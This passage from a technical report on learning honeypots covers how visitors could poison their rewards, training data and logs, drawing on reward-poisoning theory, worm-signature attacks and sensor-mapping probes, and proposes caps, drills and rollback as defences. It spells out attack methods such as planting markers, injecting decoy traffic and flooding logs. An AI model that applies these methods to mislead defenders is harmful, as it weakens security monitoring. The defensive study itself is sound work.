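The paper does not specify a unit for the payload term. Mfogo and colleagues also propose measuring payloads by their total size in bytes and the number of distinct command types. If the term counted bytes, a single kilobyte of junk would lower the loss by about 400, and neither realism nor session length would matter. A builder has to put the three terms on comparable scales before weights like 0.6 and 0.4 mean anything.

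*An Adaptive Multi-Layered Honeynet Architecture for Threat Behavior Analysis via Deep Learning* (Möller, 2025) describes a newer system that has the same weakness, although it does not use a GAN. In this prototype, developed with Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, a reinforcement-learning program decides when to move a visitor from a simple sensor to a high-interaction honeypot. The program is rewarded according to how much log data results. Möller warns that it could therefore earn more from a noisy, unskilled attacker than from a skilled one who takes a few critical actions. Möller suggests basing the reward on anomaly scores instead, but still considers reward design an open problem. Anomaly scores also have a weakness, because random junk is unusual too.

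### Answers from other people's devices

GAN-AIIPot's database gives outsiders a second way to influence the honeypot. When a visitor sends a request that is not in the database, a request evaluator classifies the connection as normal or as an attack. The system sends requests from normal connections to all the devices on the local network, and requests from attacks to devices with open ports on the internet. It then stores the devices' answers for later use.

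This means the requests most likely to be attacks go to other people's machines. Mfogo and colleagues cite IoTCandyJar as the model for this step, but Luo and colleagues used detection rules and a firewall to look for exploit code, and did not forward any request in which they found it. A defender who followed the GAN-AIIPot design could relay attacks to strangers, with serious legal and ethical consequences.

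Mistakes in the other direction are also dangerous, because if the evaluator wrongly classifies a malicious request as safe, the system sends it to every device on the local network. The reported accuracy of 99.4% comes from tests on a standard dataset of network traffic, not on requests from visitors trying to get past the evaluator.

An attacker who runs a device on the internet could also use the forwarding to recognise the honeypot. The attacker would send it a distinctive request and watch for that request on their own device. If it arrived, the attacker would know that the first machine was not an ordinary camera or router. This works only if the honeypot happens to forward the request to that device. IoTCandyJar drew on a list of more than 40,000 addresses, compiled partly from public search engines. If a honeypot forwarded each request to 100 addresses picked at random from such a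 list, and the attacker ran 100 of the listed devices, one test request would have a 22% chance of reaching the attacker. With ten requests, the chance of at least one arriving would be 92%.

The attacker's device could also return a false answer, which the honeypot would store and might later give to other visitors. The honeypot would have hundreds of stored answers to choose from, so it would rarely pick the false one by chance. But the attacker could make it more common by prolonging every session in which it appeared, which would increase the reward for giving it.

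These risks are inferences from the published design, and nobody has demonstrated them on GAN-AIIPot. They are fairly easy to avoid. A builder can send unfamiliar requests only to isolated devices that the organisation owns, and return an ordinary error message when none of those devices can answer. This captures fewer kinds of behaviour, but it stops the honeypot from forwarding attackers' requests to other people's devices and storing the replies in its database.

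### What research on false rewards predicts

Researchers have studied false rewards most thoroughly in bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. A honeypot choosing among replies to one request faces much the same task. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2018) describes an attacker who can alter each reward before the learner receives it and wants the learner to choose a particular option. The attacker makes the other options look worse whenever the learner tries them. The learner soon tries them only rarely, so the attacker seldom has to intervene. The total alteration required over T rounds grows in proportion to log T, so it only doubles between a thousand rounds and a million.

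Some bandit algorithms are designed for hostile conditions and do not assume that each option has a stable average reward. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) proves that attackers can steer these too, with total tampering that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) points to a somewhat more encouraging line of research for defenders, on randomised algorithms that aim to keep losses low despite corrupted rewards.

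A honeypot visitor has less power than the attackers in these models, because one visitor cannot alter the rewards from other visitors' sessions. Genuine visitors keep supplying accurate rewards, so an attacker has to keep supplying false ones. The logarithmic result therefore shows how easily false rewards can mislead a learner, but it is not an estimate of how many sessions an attacker would need.

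Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, extend the analysis to Q-learning, where an action affects later situations as well as the immediate reward. They use costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. If the attacker's changes are bounded and always the same for a given situation and action, learning still converges, but to values based on the false costs. The learning process can therefore look perfectly healthy. Huang and Zhu also limit how far the values can move:

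$$\|\tilde Q^{*}-Q^{*}\|\le\frac{\|\tilde c-c\|}{1-\beta}$$

Here c and c̃ are the true and false costs, Q* and Q̃* are the values learned from each, and β plays the same role as γ above. The error in the values can be up to ten times the error in the costs at β = 0.9, but at most twice the error in the costs at β = 0.5.

The same formula gives a region of safety. The attacker cannot succeed with changes smaller than (1 − β)D, where D is the distance from the true values to the nearest set of values that would produce the attacker's preferred behaviour. This supports limiting rewards, because the limit also restricts how far an attacker can falsify them. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 7 and the attacker controls 10% of the sessions for every request and reply. The attacker can then shift the average reward by at most 0.7, which is too little to succeed if D is greater than 7 at β = 0.9, or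 greater than 1.4 at β = 0.5. When two replies are almost equally good, D is tiny and even a slight shift can change which one the honeypot chooses.

This calculation is only a guide, because Huang and Zhu's attacker changes only the costs. A honeypot visitor also chooses the next request, which affects the situations the system learns about. A builder would also have to guess the attacker's preferred behaviour to calculate D.

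Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Can You Poison Rewards* that some linear Markov decision processes, in which rewards and next situations depend linearly on a set of features, are harder to attack than others. Their test solves an optimisation problem to determine whether an attacker could make every alternative to the target behaviour look worse while leaving the rewards for the target behaviour unchanged. If so, the total alteration needed grows more slowly than the number of episodes; otherwise it grows in proportion to it, even against a standard algorithm with no special protection. The test also distinguished easy targets from hard ones in more complex simulated tasks, though the guarantee does not extend to them. Using it on a honeypot would require a good model of how visitors respond, which few builders have.

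*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) studies a situation closer to the honeypot's, in which the attacker cannot tamper with any signal and misleads the defender only by behaving as if it had different preferences. In their example, a defender has one guard for two targets and loses 1 if an attack on either succeeds. A successful attack on target A is worth 3 to the attacker, and one on target B is worth 1. A defender who learns this will guard A three quarters of the time. The attacker then gains 0.75 on average and the defender loses 0.25. If the attacker behaves as though both targets were worth 1, the defender learns to guard each half the time. The attacker can then gain 1.5 on average by attacking A, and the defender's average loss doubles to 0.5.

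Gan and colleagues proved that the attacker's best pretence can always lead the defender to the maximin strategy, the plan that does best in the worst case. The defender could have worked out that plan without observing anyone, so it gained nothing by learning. They propose that the defender commit in advance to a rule that does not exactly follow what it learns. In the example, guarding B 49% of the time instead of 50% would force an attacker who kept up the pretence to attack B and get about 0.5, less than the 0.75 available from honest behaviour. A simpler version adds randomness to the outcome. In simulated games, ignoring manipulation did the defender little harm until the researchers included an attacker type whose interests were directly opposed to the defender's, and then the harm was large.

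The remedy relies on the attacker keeping up the pretence, but an attacker can avoid this by training the honeypot from one set of addresses and exploiting the result from another. *Strategic Learning for Active, Adaptive, and Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2019) also warns that attackers who know about the learning process may try to interrupt it, and that their behaviour can change abruptly.

### Limiting what visitors can teach

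The simplest protection is to cap the reward from any one session. Suppose reply A keeps genuine visitors for an average of four exchanges and reply B for two, and the honeypot chooses the reply with the higher average. The table gives the share of B's sessions an attacker would need to control to put B ahead, assuming the cap leaves the genuine averages unchanged.

| Most exchanges that count | Share of B's sessions needed |
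|---|---|
| 100 | 2% |
| 10 | 25% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 4 | Cannot put B ahead |

Penalties also need a limit. If an attacker's sessions each end after one exchange and produce a reward of 1, they would have to make up two thirds of A's sessions to pull its average below B's. With a penalty of −10 for leaving early, about 14% would be enough.

A cap also helps with the GAN-AIIPot loss, but only if it is tight. In the earlier example, counting at most five exchanges still leaves B ahead, with a loss of −2.31 against −2.09 for A. Counting at most four raises B's loss to −1.71 and puts A ahead. But the honeypot could then no longer distinguish a session of four exchanges from one of 20, and the longest sessions may be the most informative. A minimum realism score avoids some of this problem. If the system rejected every reply that scored below 0.8, for example, it would reject B regardless of session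 length. The discriminator can also make mistakes, so a minimum score works best alongside a cap.

Limiting each source's contribution stops one computer from supplying a large share of the rewards. If each address had counted equally in the GAN-AIIPot deployment, an outsider would have needed 143 extra addresses instead of one to make up a tenth of the total. Someone who controls a network of hijacked devices could do that without much difficulty. As with scan data, the builder should limit the contribution of whole networks and hosting providers as well as single addresses, and can also treat sessions with nearly identical requests as one source.

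Updating in batches, perhaps once a week, gives the operator time to check for sudden changes before they take effect. It also delays the feedback an attacker would use to judge whether the manipulation was working. Batching may also improve learning, since Mfogo and colleagues blame constant real-time updates for AIIPot's failure to settle on the best replies. Batching is less useful against patient attackers. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that consistent reward changes over time could greatly reduce learning efficiency, despite a defence that verified timestamps.

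The operator can also keep a frozen baseline, a copy of the model that never learns from visitors, and assign some visitors to it at random. Luo and colleagues did something similar by leaving two of their five honeypots on random replies. The operator should compare the two versions on realism and on the quality of the intelligence they collect, because an attacker who prolongs sessions can make the manipulated version look better on session length alone. If the learned version does worse, the operator should restore the baseline. In a design like GAN-AIIPot, keeping η below a fixed limit would also ensure that BERT's output always had some influence.

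Rewards that are hard to fake would protect the system best. Attackers can easily generate extra exchanges and bytes. Luo and colleagues suggest rewarding replies that draw known exploits, but an attacker can copy those from public sources. Attackers have much more to lose by using an unrecorded exploit, because using it on a honeypot reveals it to the defender. The reward should depend on what the code does, since attackers can easily alter old malware to look new.

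Such events are rare, however, and rare rewards make learning slow. If one reply drew new malware in 2% of sessions and another in 1%, the honeypot would need about 2,300 sessions with each reply for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. GAN-AIIPot received only 9,235 requests of all kinds in 20 days, and a honeypot has many more than two replies to compare. *Strategic Learning* suggests reusing experience with similar attackers to speed up learning, which would help only if the earlier experience was genuine.

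Adapting more slowly may lose little, because there is still limited evidence that adaptation helps. *Adversarial Honeypot Detection and Deployment with Reinforcement Learning* (Ouwehand, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, pitted a program learning to detect honeypots in a simulated network against one learning to disguise them. The results suggest that learning can improve detection even when the defender is also learning. A honeypot with a few hundred requests a day also changes slowly enough for a person to approve each batch of new replies. This would be safer than letting visitors change a live model directly, although a new wave of attacks could end before the honeypot learned to respond.

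## Reusing honeypot logs for retraining and threat intelligence

A honeypot that never changes its behaviour during a session can learn from visitors later through its logs. Operators use the logs to train the next version of a model, write detection rules and report on what attackers are doing. This loop takes days or months, whereas live reward signals can change a honeypot's next reply.

The delay gives operators time to check the data, but the assumption that all honeypot traffic is hostile discourages them from asking whether it is also misleading. Attackers can craft their traffic to put misleading entries in the log. Researchers demonstrated this in 2006 on systems that automatically generated detection rules from captured traffic.

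### Signatures written from captured traffic

Worms are programs that copy themselves from computer to computer. They once spread faster than analysts could write signatures, the patterns firewalls use to recognise an attack. Researchers therefore built software to write signatures automatically, often from honeypot traffic. One such system, Polygraph, targeted worms that change most of their content with every copy. It looked for the few bytes that must stay the same for the attack to work.

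*Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) showed that a worm could defeat the signature generator Polygraph by sending a harmless fake with each infection attempt. A honeypot stores both. The fake shares some random strings with the real attempt but lacks the bytes that the attack needs. Polygraph groups similar traffic before extracting patterns, so it tends to pair each attempt with its own fake instead of with other copies of the worm. The resulting signature describes random strings that will probably never appear again.

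Polygraph also produced a signature that scored each string and flagged traffic with a high total. To mislead this signature, the attacker put text fragments found in 5% to 20% of ordinary web requests into the fakes, which made innocent requests score higher than the worm.

Polygraph's designers had reported that it could tolerate 80% noise in its suspicious traffic, and one fake per attempt produced only 50%. Perdisci and colleagues wrote their own version of Polygraph, since the original was not public, and ran two sets of simulations. One fake per attempt left the system without a useful signature of any kind in 44% of runs in one set and 20% in the other. Two fakes per attempt raised these figures to 62% and 85%. In a separate test, the strictest scoring threshold that still caught the worm also flagged 11.74% of innocent requests. Any stricter threshold missed every copy of the worm.

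A defender can exclude such fakes by keeping only traffic that actually compromises a test machine. But Newsome, Karp and Song showed in *Paragraph* that an attacker can mislead the system with genuine attacks alone. In their "red herring" attack, every copy of a worm carries 400 irrelevant strings, so a signature that requires everything the samples have in common will require all 400. The worm then drops one string, and the signature misses the new copies until the system captures one and updates. The worm can repeat this for each of the 400 strings.

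A simpler version includes each of α irrelevant strings with probability p. After s samples, about αpˢ of the strings have appeared every time and are therefore in the signature. A new copy matches only if it contains all of those, so the expected share of copies that the signature misses is

$$F(s)=1-p^{\,\alpha p^{s}}$$

With 400 strings and p = 0.995, the signature still misses 70% of new copies after 100 samples.

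Newsome and colleagues modelled a worm spreading among a million vulnerable computers while defenders monitored 1,000 addresses. Without red herrings, the defenders needed five samples, and the worm infected 4,990 computers, or about 0.5%. Dropping the red-herring strings one at a time raised the total to 330,000, and the simpler version of the attack raised it to 305,000. The model assumed that every updated signature reached all defenders instantly, so real delays would have made the result worse.

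The scoring signature resisted red herrings, but if the irrelevant strings also occurred together in a small share of legitimate traffic, the system had to either flag that traffic or miss the worm, however many samples it collected. Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008), in *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, later proved limits on how quickly any such pattern-extracting system can reach an accurate signature when attackers interfere.

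Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, described attackers who try to make the system produce signatures that match normal traffic, so that the defender's own filter blocks legitimate users. The 11.74% error rate in Perdisci and colleagues' test indicates the possible scale, since a firewall that enforced that signature would have blocked nearly one legitimate request in eight.

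A similar tactic appeared in October 2024 against Tor, an anonymity network that passes traffic through volunteers' computers, called relays. According to Osservatorio Nessuno's *Censorship attack against the Tor network* (2024), an attacker forged the relays' addresses as the source of hostile traffic sent to honeypots and to networks that send abuse complaints, sometimes automatically. SecurityWeek's *IP Spoofing Attack Tried to Disrupt Tor Network* reports that the complaints led internet providers to take some relays offline. The Tor Project's *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024) says that investigators found the source and shut it down on November 7, and that Tor's users noticed no effect.

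### Which lessons apply to generative models

The gap between 80% and 50% noise in the Polygraph results is relevant to any model that learns from logs. Testing a model by adding random noise to its training data shows little about how well it resists noise that an attacker has designed.

Attackers can poison the logs even when the operator confirms that every session contains a real attack. Suppose a honeypot learns which replies to give from the requests that accompany successful exploits. An attacker could add the same irrelevant request to hundreds of genuine exploits, and the model might learn to treat that request as a sign of an attack. Slow retraining makes this worse, because the attacker can drop the request after each update and start using another. With monthly retraining, ten irrelevant requests used in turn could mislead the system for most of a year.

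The infection figures do not transfer to GANs, because Polygraph's strictest signatures fail as soon as one required string is missing, whereas a GAN learns how often features occur and would usually change only a little. An allergy attack also needs something that acts on the logs automatically, such as a firewall rule or an abuse complaint. A distorted generator produces poor decoys but does not block anyone's traffic. Operators who use the same logs for retraining and threat intelligence should therefore apply stricter checks to the rules than to the training data.

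### Published statistics that reveal the sensors

Attackers also gain information when operators publish what their sensors record. The SANS Internet Storm Center, a long-running monitoring project, collects firewall and honeypot logs through a system called DShield. In 2005, about 2,000 organisations contributed logs, and the centre published daily totals for each port but not the sensors' locations.

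*Mapping Internet Sensors With Probe Response Attacks* (Bethencourt, Franklin and Vernon, 2005) showed how an attacker could locate sensors from the published totals for each port. The attacker sends packets on a rarely used port to a large block of addresses, then checks whether the published total for that port rises. If it does, the attacker divides the block into smaller ones and tests each of them; if not, the block contains no sensors. Thousands of ports have little other traffic, so the attacker can test many blocks at once by using a different port for each.

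In simulations based on the centre's real sensor addresses, an attacker with 38.4 megabits per second of upload capacity found all 687,340 addresses in 4 days and 16 hours. About 250 home cable connections could supply that capacity at the time. With a twenty-fifth of it, the attacker needed just under 34 days. Someone with the list could avoid the sensors or flood them with misleading activity. Bethencourt and colleagues considered the damage essentially permanent, because organisations cannot easily change their addresses.

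Sharing honeypot logs can reveal which machines are decoys, because almost any detail a visitor controls can serve as a marker, including the content of an attack. If an attacker sends a different string to each suspected decoy and one of the strings appears in a threat report, the attacker knows which machine recorded it. A model trained on the logs could also leak markers by repeating one visitor's text to another, although nobody appears to have tested this on a GAN.

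### How one source can fill a log

On November 1, 2023, a DShield honeypot in a volunteer's home recorded 4,454,361 web requests from one address and 932 from the next busiest. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Overflowing Web Honeypot Logs* reports an even larger burst on September 26, with 12,988,686 requests from the same address and 5,713 from the next busiest. The honeypot's daily web log was usually about 8 megabytes, but the largest exceeded 9 gigabytes.

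The requests may have come from an ordinary vulnerability scan. Many contained the name of Qualys, a company that sells scanning software, though the volunteer, Jesse La Grew, found no Qualys document listing the address. The source identified itself as dozens of different browsers and programs, so counting browser names would have made one visitor look like dozens.

The flood also filled La Grew's log-analysis system to its storage limit, so the system deleted older records, leaving too little data to chart the previous two months. La Grew still had the original files, but an operator without copies would have lost those records. An attacker could use the same method to remove the record of an earlier intrusion.

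Log volumes have since grown. In SANS Internet Storm Center's *DShield Honeypot Log Volume Increase* (2025), La Grew describes a honeypot that produced nearly 58 gigabytes of web logs in a day, up from an earlier record of about 35. Several others exceeded 20 gigabytes a day. Volume still rose when La Grew excluded every network that had sent more than a million requests in a day.

Two networks, with eight addresses between them, sent about half of the requests in La Grew's table of busy networks. Two web paths accounted for about 97% of the requests, so a model trained on the raw logs would learn mainly about those paths. The address from 2023 was still active and had requested more than 18,000 different paths, which is consistent with a vulnerability scanner.

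### Honeypots that report a false state

Visitors can also change what a honeypot shows to other people. Cordeiro and colleagues found that GasPot, the fuel-gauge honeypot in their Rouxii study, accepted a command to change its station name without checking who sent it. They replaced the name with a message saying that the device was a honeypot. GasPot kept running and included the message in later replies, and would have done so until someone overwrote it or reset the program.

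The sessions after such a change matter most to a builder who retrains on logs. Visitors who read the message may leave at once, which will make the original configuration look unconvincing in the log. The builder may then remove a good decoy from the next model. Operators can prevent this by restoring each decoy to a known state between visitors and storing that state with every session.

Cordeiro and colleagues also made the industrial honeypot Conpot stop answering while its ports still appeared open, and Conpot's log recorded nothing about the failure. An operator could mistake the silence for a lack of interest from attackers. A simple safeguard is to send each decoy a harmless request at regular intervals and check that it replies and logs the request.

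### Drift without an attacker

Retraining on logs can distort a model even if no visitor tries to manipulate it. A log contains only what visitors did with the decoys available to them. If a model rarely generates storage devices, the log will contain few attacks on storage devices, and a model retrained on that log is unlikely to generate more of them.

Suppose a builder weights each type of decoy by the number of log entries it attracted. If type i makes up a share pᵢ of the decoys and attracts vᵢ entries per decoy, its share in the next model is

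$$p_i'=\frac{p_i v_i}{\sum_j p_j v_j}$$

If a fleet starts with equal numbers of web servers and storage devices, and each web server attracts twice as many log entries as each storage device, the ratio of web servers to storage devices doubles with every retraining. After five rounds, web servers make up 97% of the fleet, although the real network hasn't changed. An attacker could start the same process by sending extra traffic to one type of device.

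Rare types can also disappear by chance, since a small sample of records may contain none of them. A model trained only on such a sample could not learn to produce them, and neither could its successors. A GAN can add to the loss if its output varies less than its training data, as happened in HoneyGAN Pots. Researchers have observed a similar loss of rare cases, called model collapse, in language and image models trained repeatedly on their own output.

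Retraining on fresh internet scans instead of logs can still create this loop, because the scans may include the builder's own decoys. The builder should keep a list of every address that has hosted a decoy and exclude scan records from those addresses.

Keeping the original data in every training set limits the drift. If half of each new set in the web-server example came from the original, evenly split data, web servers would level off at 64% of the fleet instead of taking it over. Newsome and colleagues also warn that a system that learns only from its latest samples may never reach a correct signature, because the attacker can keep changing the misleading features.

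### Rules for handling logs

No published study has tested a full set of log-handling rules on a GAN-based honeypot. The following measures are based on the failures described above and take little effort compared with rebuilding a corrupted model.

The operator should keep the original logs and store them separately from the analysis system, so that a flood of new entries cannot push out older records. Each session record should include the version and state of the decoy that recorded it. An alert for unusual log volume gives early warning, but the operator has to update the normal range as traffic grows.

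**Limit each source's weight.** The table applies four ways of counting to the ten busiest addresses in the log of November 1, 2023.

| How entries count | Share of the busiest address |
|---|---|
| Every entry counts equally | 99.9% |
| Square root of each address's total | 92% |
| At most 1,000 entries per address | 21% |
| Each address counts once | 10% |

Taking the square root, a common way to reduce the effect of large values, barely helps here. A limit per address is also not enough by itself, because one network in La Grew's 2025 table sent requests from 252 of its 256 addresses. The operator should set a limit per network as well. The operator should count only completed connections for anything that could lead to blocking or a complaint, because a sender with a forged address normally cannot receive the replies needed to complete one.

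**Removing duplicates but saving their counts** would greatly shrink a log dominated by two web paths. It would do much less against the scanner that requested 18,000 different paths, so it cannot replace the limits on sources. The counts are still useful for measuring how widespread an attack is.

The operator can quarantine each batch of new data for a few weeks before retraining, then train one model with it and one without it. If the new batch sharply changes how often some type of decoy appears, a person should find out which sources caused the change. Waiting does not stop a patient attacker, however. Newsome and colleagues point out that someone could plant misleading features in a system's sample of normal traffic before finding a vulnerability to exploit.

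Honeypot logs should be compared with data from sensors that the attacker cannot link to the honeypot. Perdisci and colleagues recommend combining observations from several sensors that analyse what traffic does, on both computers and networks. The comparison sensors should use different hosting providers and stay out of public reports, or an attacker could find them with probes and mislead them too. Activity that appears on only one fleet deserves a closer look before it enters the training data. It may still be real, because a skilled intruder may be targeting that organisation.

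Keeping versions of both models and data lets operators recover from poisoning they discover late. Suppose an operator retrains weekly and finds that a batch from ten weeks ago was false. Last week's model also learned from it, so the operator has to restore the last model trained before that batch was added and retrain from there. The later logs also need checking, because they record how visitors reacted to decoys from a corrupted model.

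Operators should delay their reports and publish less data in them. A delay slows an attacker who needs many rounds of probing, but Bethencourt and colleagues note that it does little against one who needs only one. They suggest combining it with other limits, such as discarding four fifths of log entries at random before producing a report. An attacker would then need about 20 probes per address to reduce the chance of missing a sensor to 1%. Operators should also remove distinctive strings from any attack they quote. These measures make reports less useful to other defenders, who may need details of a new attack within hours. An operator can therefore share fuller data sooner with a small group of trusted organisations.

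## Deciding whether to deploy: acceptance tests, monitoring and simpler alternatives

Defending a GAN-based honeypot requires verified data, separate detectors and people to review unusual records. That effort is worthwhile only if the GAN offers something a simpler decoy does not, and on current evidence it rarely does. A team that still has a reason to use one can, before deployment, test how easily planted data reaches the decoys and agree on what would make them switch it off.

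### What is in use today

The published work does not appear to document a GAN-based honeypot in routine production use. The closest is GAN-AIIPot, which ran on Google's cloud for a 20-day trial. The studies of these systems also record no attacks on them, but this is weak evidence of safety, because few people run such systems and a victim of poisoning might not notice or disclose it.

| | Demonstrated in research | Seen in use |
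|---|---|---|
| GAN-made decoys | Laboratory tests and one short field trial | No documented production system |
| False machines in scan data | Test honeypots that scanners indexed | Tens of thousands, with no sign that anyone aimed them at a GAN |
| Poisoned or sabotaged GANs | Experiments on images and tables | No documented attack on a honeypot's GAN |
| Feedback manipulation | Theory and simulations | No documented attack on a learning honeypot |

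Other kinds of generative decoy have reached live use. Bridges and colleagues note that the web-infrastructure company Cloudflare uses generative AI to create decoy web pages that keep malicious scrapers busy, though they don't describe the system as a GAN. They found only incremental progress in real deployments of language-model honeypots.

Most widely available honeypots do not learn. According to *Chameleon* (2026), the behaviour of the open-source programs Cowrie and T-Pot is fixed at deployment, and the commercial products it names do not connect their replies to a live machine-learning system. The paper presents an adaptive honeypot to fill this gap, so it may overstate the gap. If its description is accurate, feedback manipulation has few targets today.

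Deception of any kind is still optional for most security teams. In *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?*, Zeltser (2026) has not seen a major security framework, contract or insurance policy require it. Larger companies have bought four of the five specialist vendors that one analyst recommended in 2021, and some identity and data-protection products now include deception features as a result. Zeltser sees renewed interest because AI helps attackers find flaws and work faster, but thinks deception may again fail to become mainstream, since defenders have more urgent problems.

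In September 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published its first guidance on decoys. Starks (2026), in *CISA promotes a fresh way to deter cyberattackers*, quotes an agency official who calls decoys a low-cost way to detect intruders already inside a network. The agency recommends starting with tripwires such as false credentials and files. Zorz (2026), in *CISA wants critical infrastructure orgs and smaller security teams to start using*, explains that drawing intruders into a controlled environment to study them comes later because it requires isolated infrastructure, mature logging and skilled staff. A honeypot that learns from its visitors needs all of these, plus people who can maintain the model.

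### A poisoning drill

A poisoning drill measures how far false records would get through the builder's own system. The tester invents a harmless marker, a valid configuration that appears nowhere in the data, and adds it to a copy of one class. The tester then runs the copy through the normal screening, trains a model on the records that pass, and counts how often the marker appears in the output.

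The table shows how many marked records three poisoning rates require in the smallest and largest operating-system classes in HoneyGAN Pots. Each rate is a share of the class. The figures in the last column hold if the model reproduces the marker as often as it appears in the training data.

| Share of the class | Marked records, QTS | Marked records, MikroTik | Samples for a 95% chance of at least one marker |
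|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1 | 60 | 5,990 |
| 1% | 17 | 1,207 | 299 |
| 10% | 186 | 13,276 | 29 |

(One record is slightly more than 0.05% of the QTS class, but it is the smallest possible test.) If the marker appears in a share r of the output, the required number of samples is

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)}$$

A real model may produce the marker more or less often than it appears in training. If the marker appeared in 1% of the training data but only 0.1% of the output, the tester would need 2,995 samples instead of 299.

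These figures apply to a conditional model that can generate the chosen class on request. An unconditional model trained on the whole dataset would be much harder to test. The 17 marked QTS records make up about 0.0045% of the data, so the tester would need about 67,000 samples.

Seeing a marker once in the GAN's output does not establish how often it appears. With 10,000 samples, the tester can usually measure a 1% rate to within 0.2 percentage points, and a small GAN can generate that many quickly. The count should include close matches as well as exact ones, because an attacker could still recognise a marker if the model changed one port.

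**How many models to train.** The tester should train at least five models with different random seeds at each poisoning rate, because results can differ widely between training runs, as they did in the associative-poisoning experiments. The tester should also train five models on clean data to check whether the GAN produces the marker without poisoning. If none of five models produces the marker, it could still appear in up to 45% of future training runs, at the 95% confidence level. If none of ten does, the limit falls to 26%.

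The highest marker rate that counts as a pass depends on how many decoys the defender plans to deploy. If the defender plans 20 decoys of one class and accepts a 5% chance that at least one carries the marker, the marker can appear in at most 0.26% of the model's outputs. To show this with 95% confidence, the tester needs about 1,170 samples without a single marker, or roughly 58 for each planned decoy. The team should set this limit before seeing the results.

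To test whether screening catches the poisoning, the tester has to plant complete scan records with addresses, dates and networks, because adding encoded grids would bypass the screening. One version of the drill can imitate a careless attacker who puts every machine with one hosting provider in the same week, and another can spread the machines across many networks and several months. The tester should record how many marked and genuine records each rule removes. A rule that stops a large attack may miss a small one. For example, a cap of 17 QTS records per network would allow all 17 marked records in the 1% test, even if they came from one network.

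This part of the drill measures how long rollback takes. The tester tells the operators, without warning, that one batch of data was false. They have to find every model trained on it, restore an earlier version, retrain without the batch and replace the affected decoys. The clock should run until the last of those decoys is gone, because loading the old model doesn't change decoys already on the network. The team fails if nobody can tell which model produced which decoy.

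All of this should happen on an isolated copy of the system, because putting marked machines on the internet would contaminate the scan data that other people use.

The drill tests only the effect of planted data, so the builder also needs to test the complete honeypot, including how easily intruders recognise it. *Make the Adversary Spend More* (2026) shows why testing the model alone is not enough. In its honeypot, Cowrie answers the commands it knows and passes the rest to a language model. The models' benchmark scores predicted their behaviour in the honeypot poorly, partly because Cowrie had already handled the easy commands. In the honeypot, one model gave plausible replies to about 57% of commands at first, and to about 100% after the researchers made fixes.

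The second figure comes from a test of 13 commands. If those were a random sample, even a perfect score would be compatible with a failure rate of 21%. According to the paper, its checks also cannot show whether a reply would pass for a real computer's, and finding out would require a blind study with people and an adversarial fingerprinting test.

### What the drill cannot find

The sample sizes above apply only if the tester knows the marker. Anyone looking for an unknown one has many candidates to check, since 5,000 configurations from HoneyGAN Pots included 1,209 distinct ones. Checking whether each also occurs in the scan data wouldn't help, because a planted configuration would be there too. A builder can therefore pass the drill and still deploy decoys that carry someone else's marker.

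The result also depends on the marker. A slight variation on a common device may survive training more easily than a strange machine, so the drill should include both. An attacker may also plant an unusual pairing of ordinary features instead of a complete configuration, so feature pairs need a separate check.

A honeypot that learns from its visitors needs another test, which should also run on an isolated copy. Test visitors can prolong every session in which a chosen harmless reply appears, increasing their share of all sessions until it reaches 10%. Simulated visitors supply the other 90%. The tester then measures whether the honeypot gives that reply to the simulated visitors more often than before.

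### Warning signs after release

Four signs are worth monitoring, but all of them have innocent explanations.

| Sign | What it may mean | Innocent explanations | What to check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruders leave early | They recognise the decoys | More one-request scanners; a decoy has stopped replying | Whether copied configurations on the same software lose visitors too |
| Intruders avoid one class | The class carries a marker or looks implausible | No current attack targets that device; a firewall blocks it | What the avoided decoys have in common |
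| Sessions get longer but bring no new payloads | Someone is training the honeypot to favour poor replies | A persistent scanner; slower replies; a tool that retries | Which sources and replies account for the increase |
| Output becomes less varied | Many planted copies, or drift from retraining on logs | A larger sample; a change in the mix of requested classes | The previous model, with the same sample size and classes |

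Visitors to honeypots on the internet often leave early. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) describes a honeypot that imitates servers running AI models. Over eight weeks, it received 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses, and 71% of those addresses sent only one request. With this much traffic, small changes in visitors' behaviour take a long time to detect. At about 42 addresses a day, an operator would need roughly a month of data before a change and another month after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 71% to 76%.

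Comparing decoded programs also gives a better measure of how much new attack code a honeypot has collected than counting requests does. Three of the addresses in the InferD deployment sent 601 requests containing code to steal login details for cloud services, but these contained only two distinct programs, the second an expanded version of the first. An operator who counted requests would have recorded hundreds of new payloads.

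Diversity figures can mislead in a similar way, because repeats become more common as a sample grows. The output of HoneyGAN Pots looked less varied in larger samples even though the model had not changed.

A lack of activity may result more from how a honeypot was deployed than from how attackers behave. Hammouchi and Lenzini planted false credentials in InferD, and nobody used them. The researchers explain that such credentials produce a signal only once attackers find them, and they plan to place some where attackers collect leaked credentials. They also warn that the most capable visitors may recognise the honeypot and leave before revealing much.

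Decoys inside a company network should receive almost no visits, so averages are of little use and each contact is worth investigating individually. Regular test requests and an occasional red-team attack can confirm that the decoys still work.

### Freeze, roll back, rotate

When a warning sign has no clear explanation, the operator should first freeze learning. The honeypot keeps running, recording visits and raising alarms, but no new data changes the model. Freezing does little harm if nothing is wrong, so the person on duty should be able to do it without approval. The operator should also save the current model, its training data and the original logs, since a rushed repair can destroy the evidence of what happened.

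Rolling back is more drastic, because it discards what the model learned correctly along with what it learned falsely. It makes sense once the operator can link the warning sign to a batch of data or a group of sources, or if the learned model performs worse than a copy that never learned from visitors. If the cause remains unclear, the operator can keep learning frozen and run both versions side by side.

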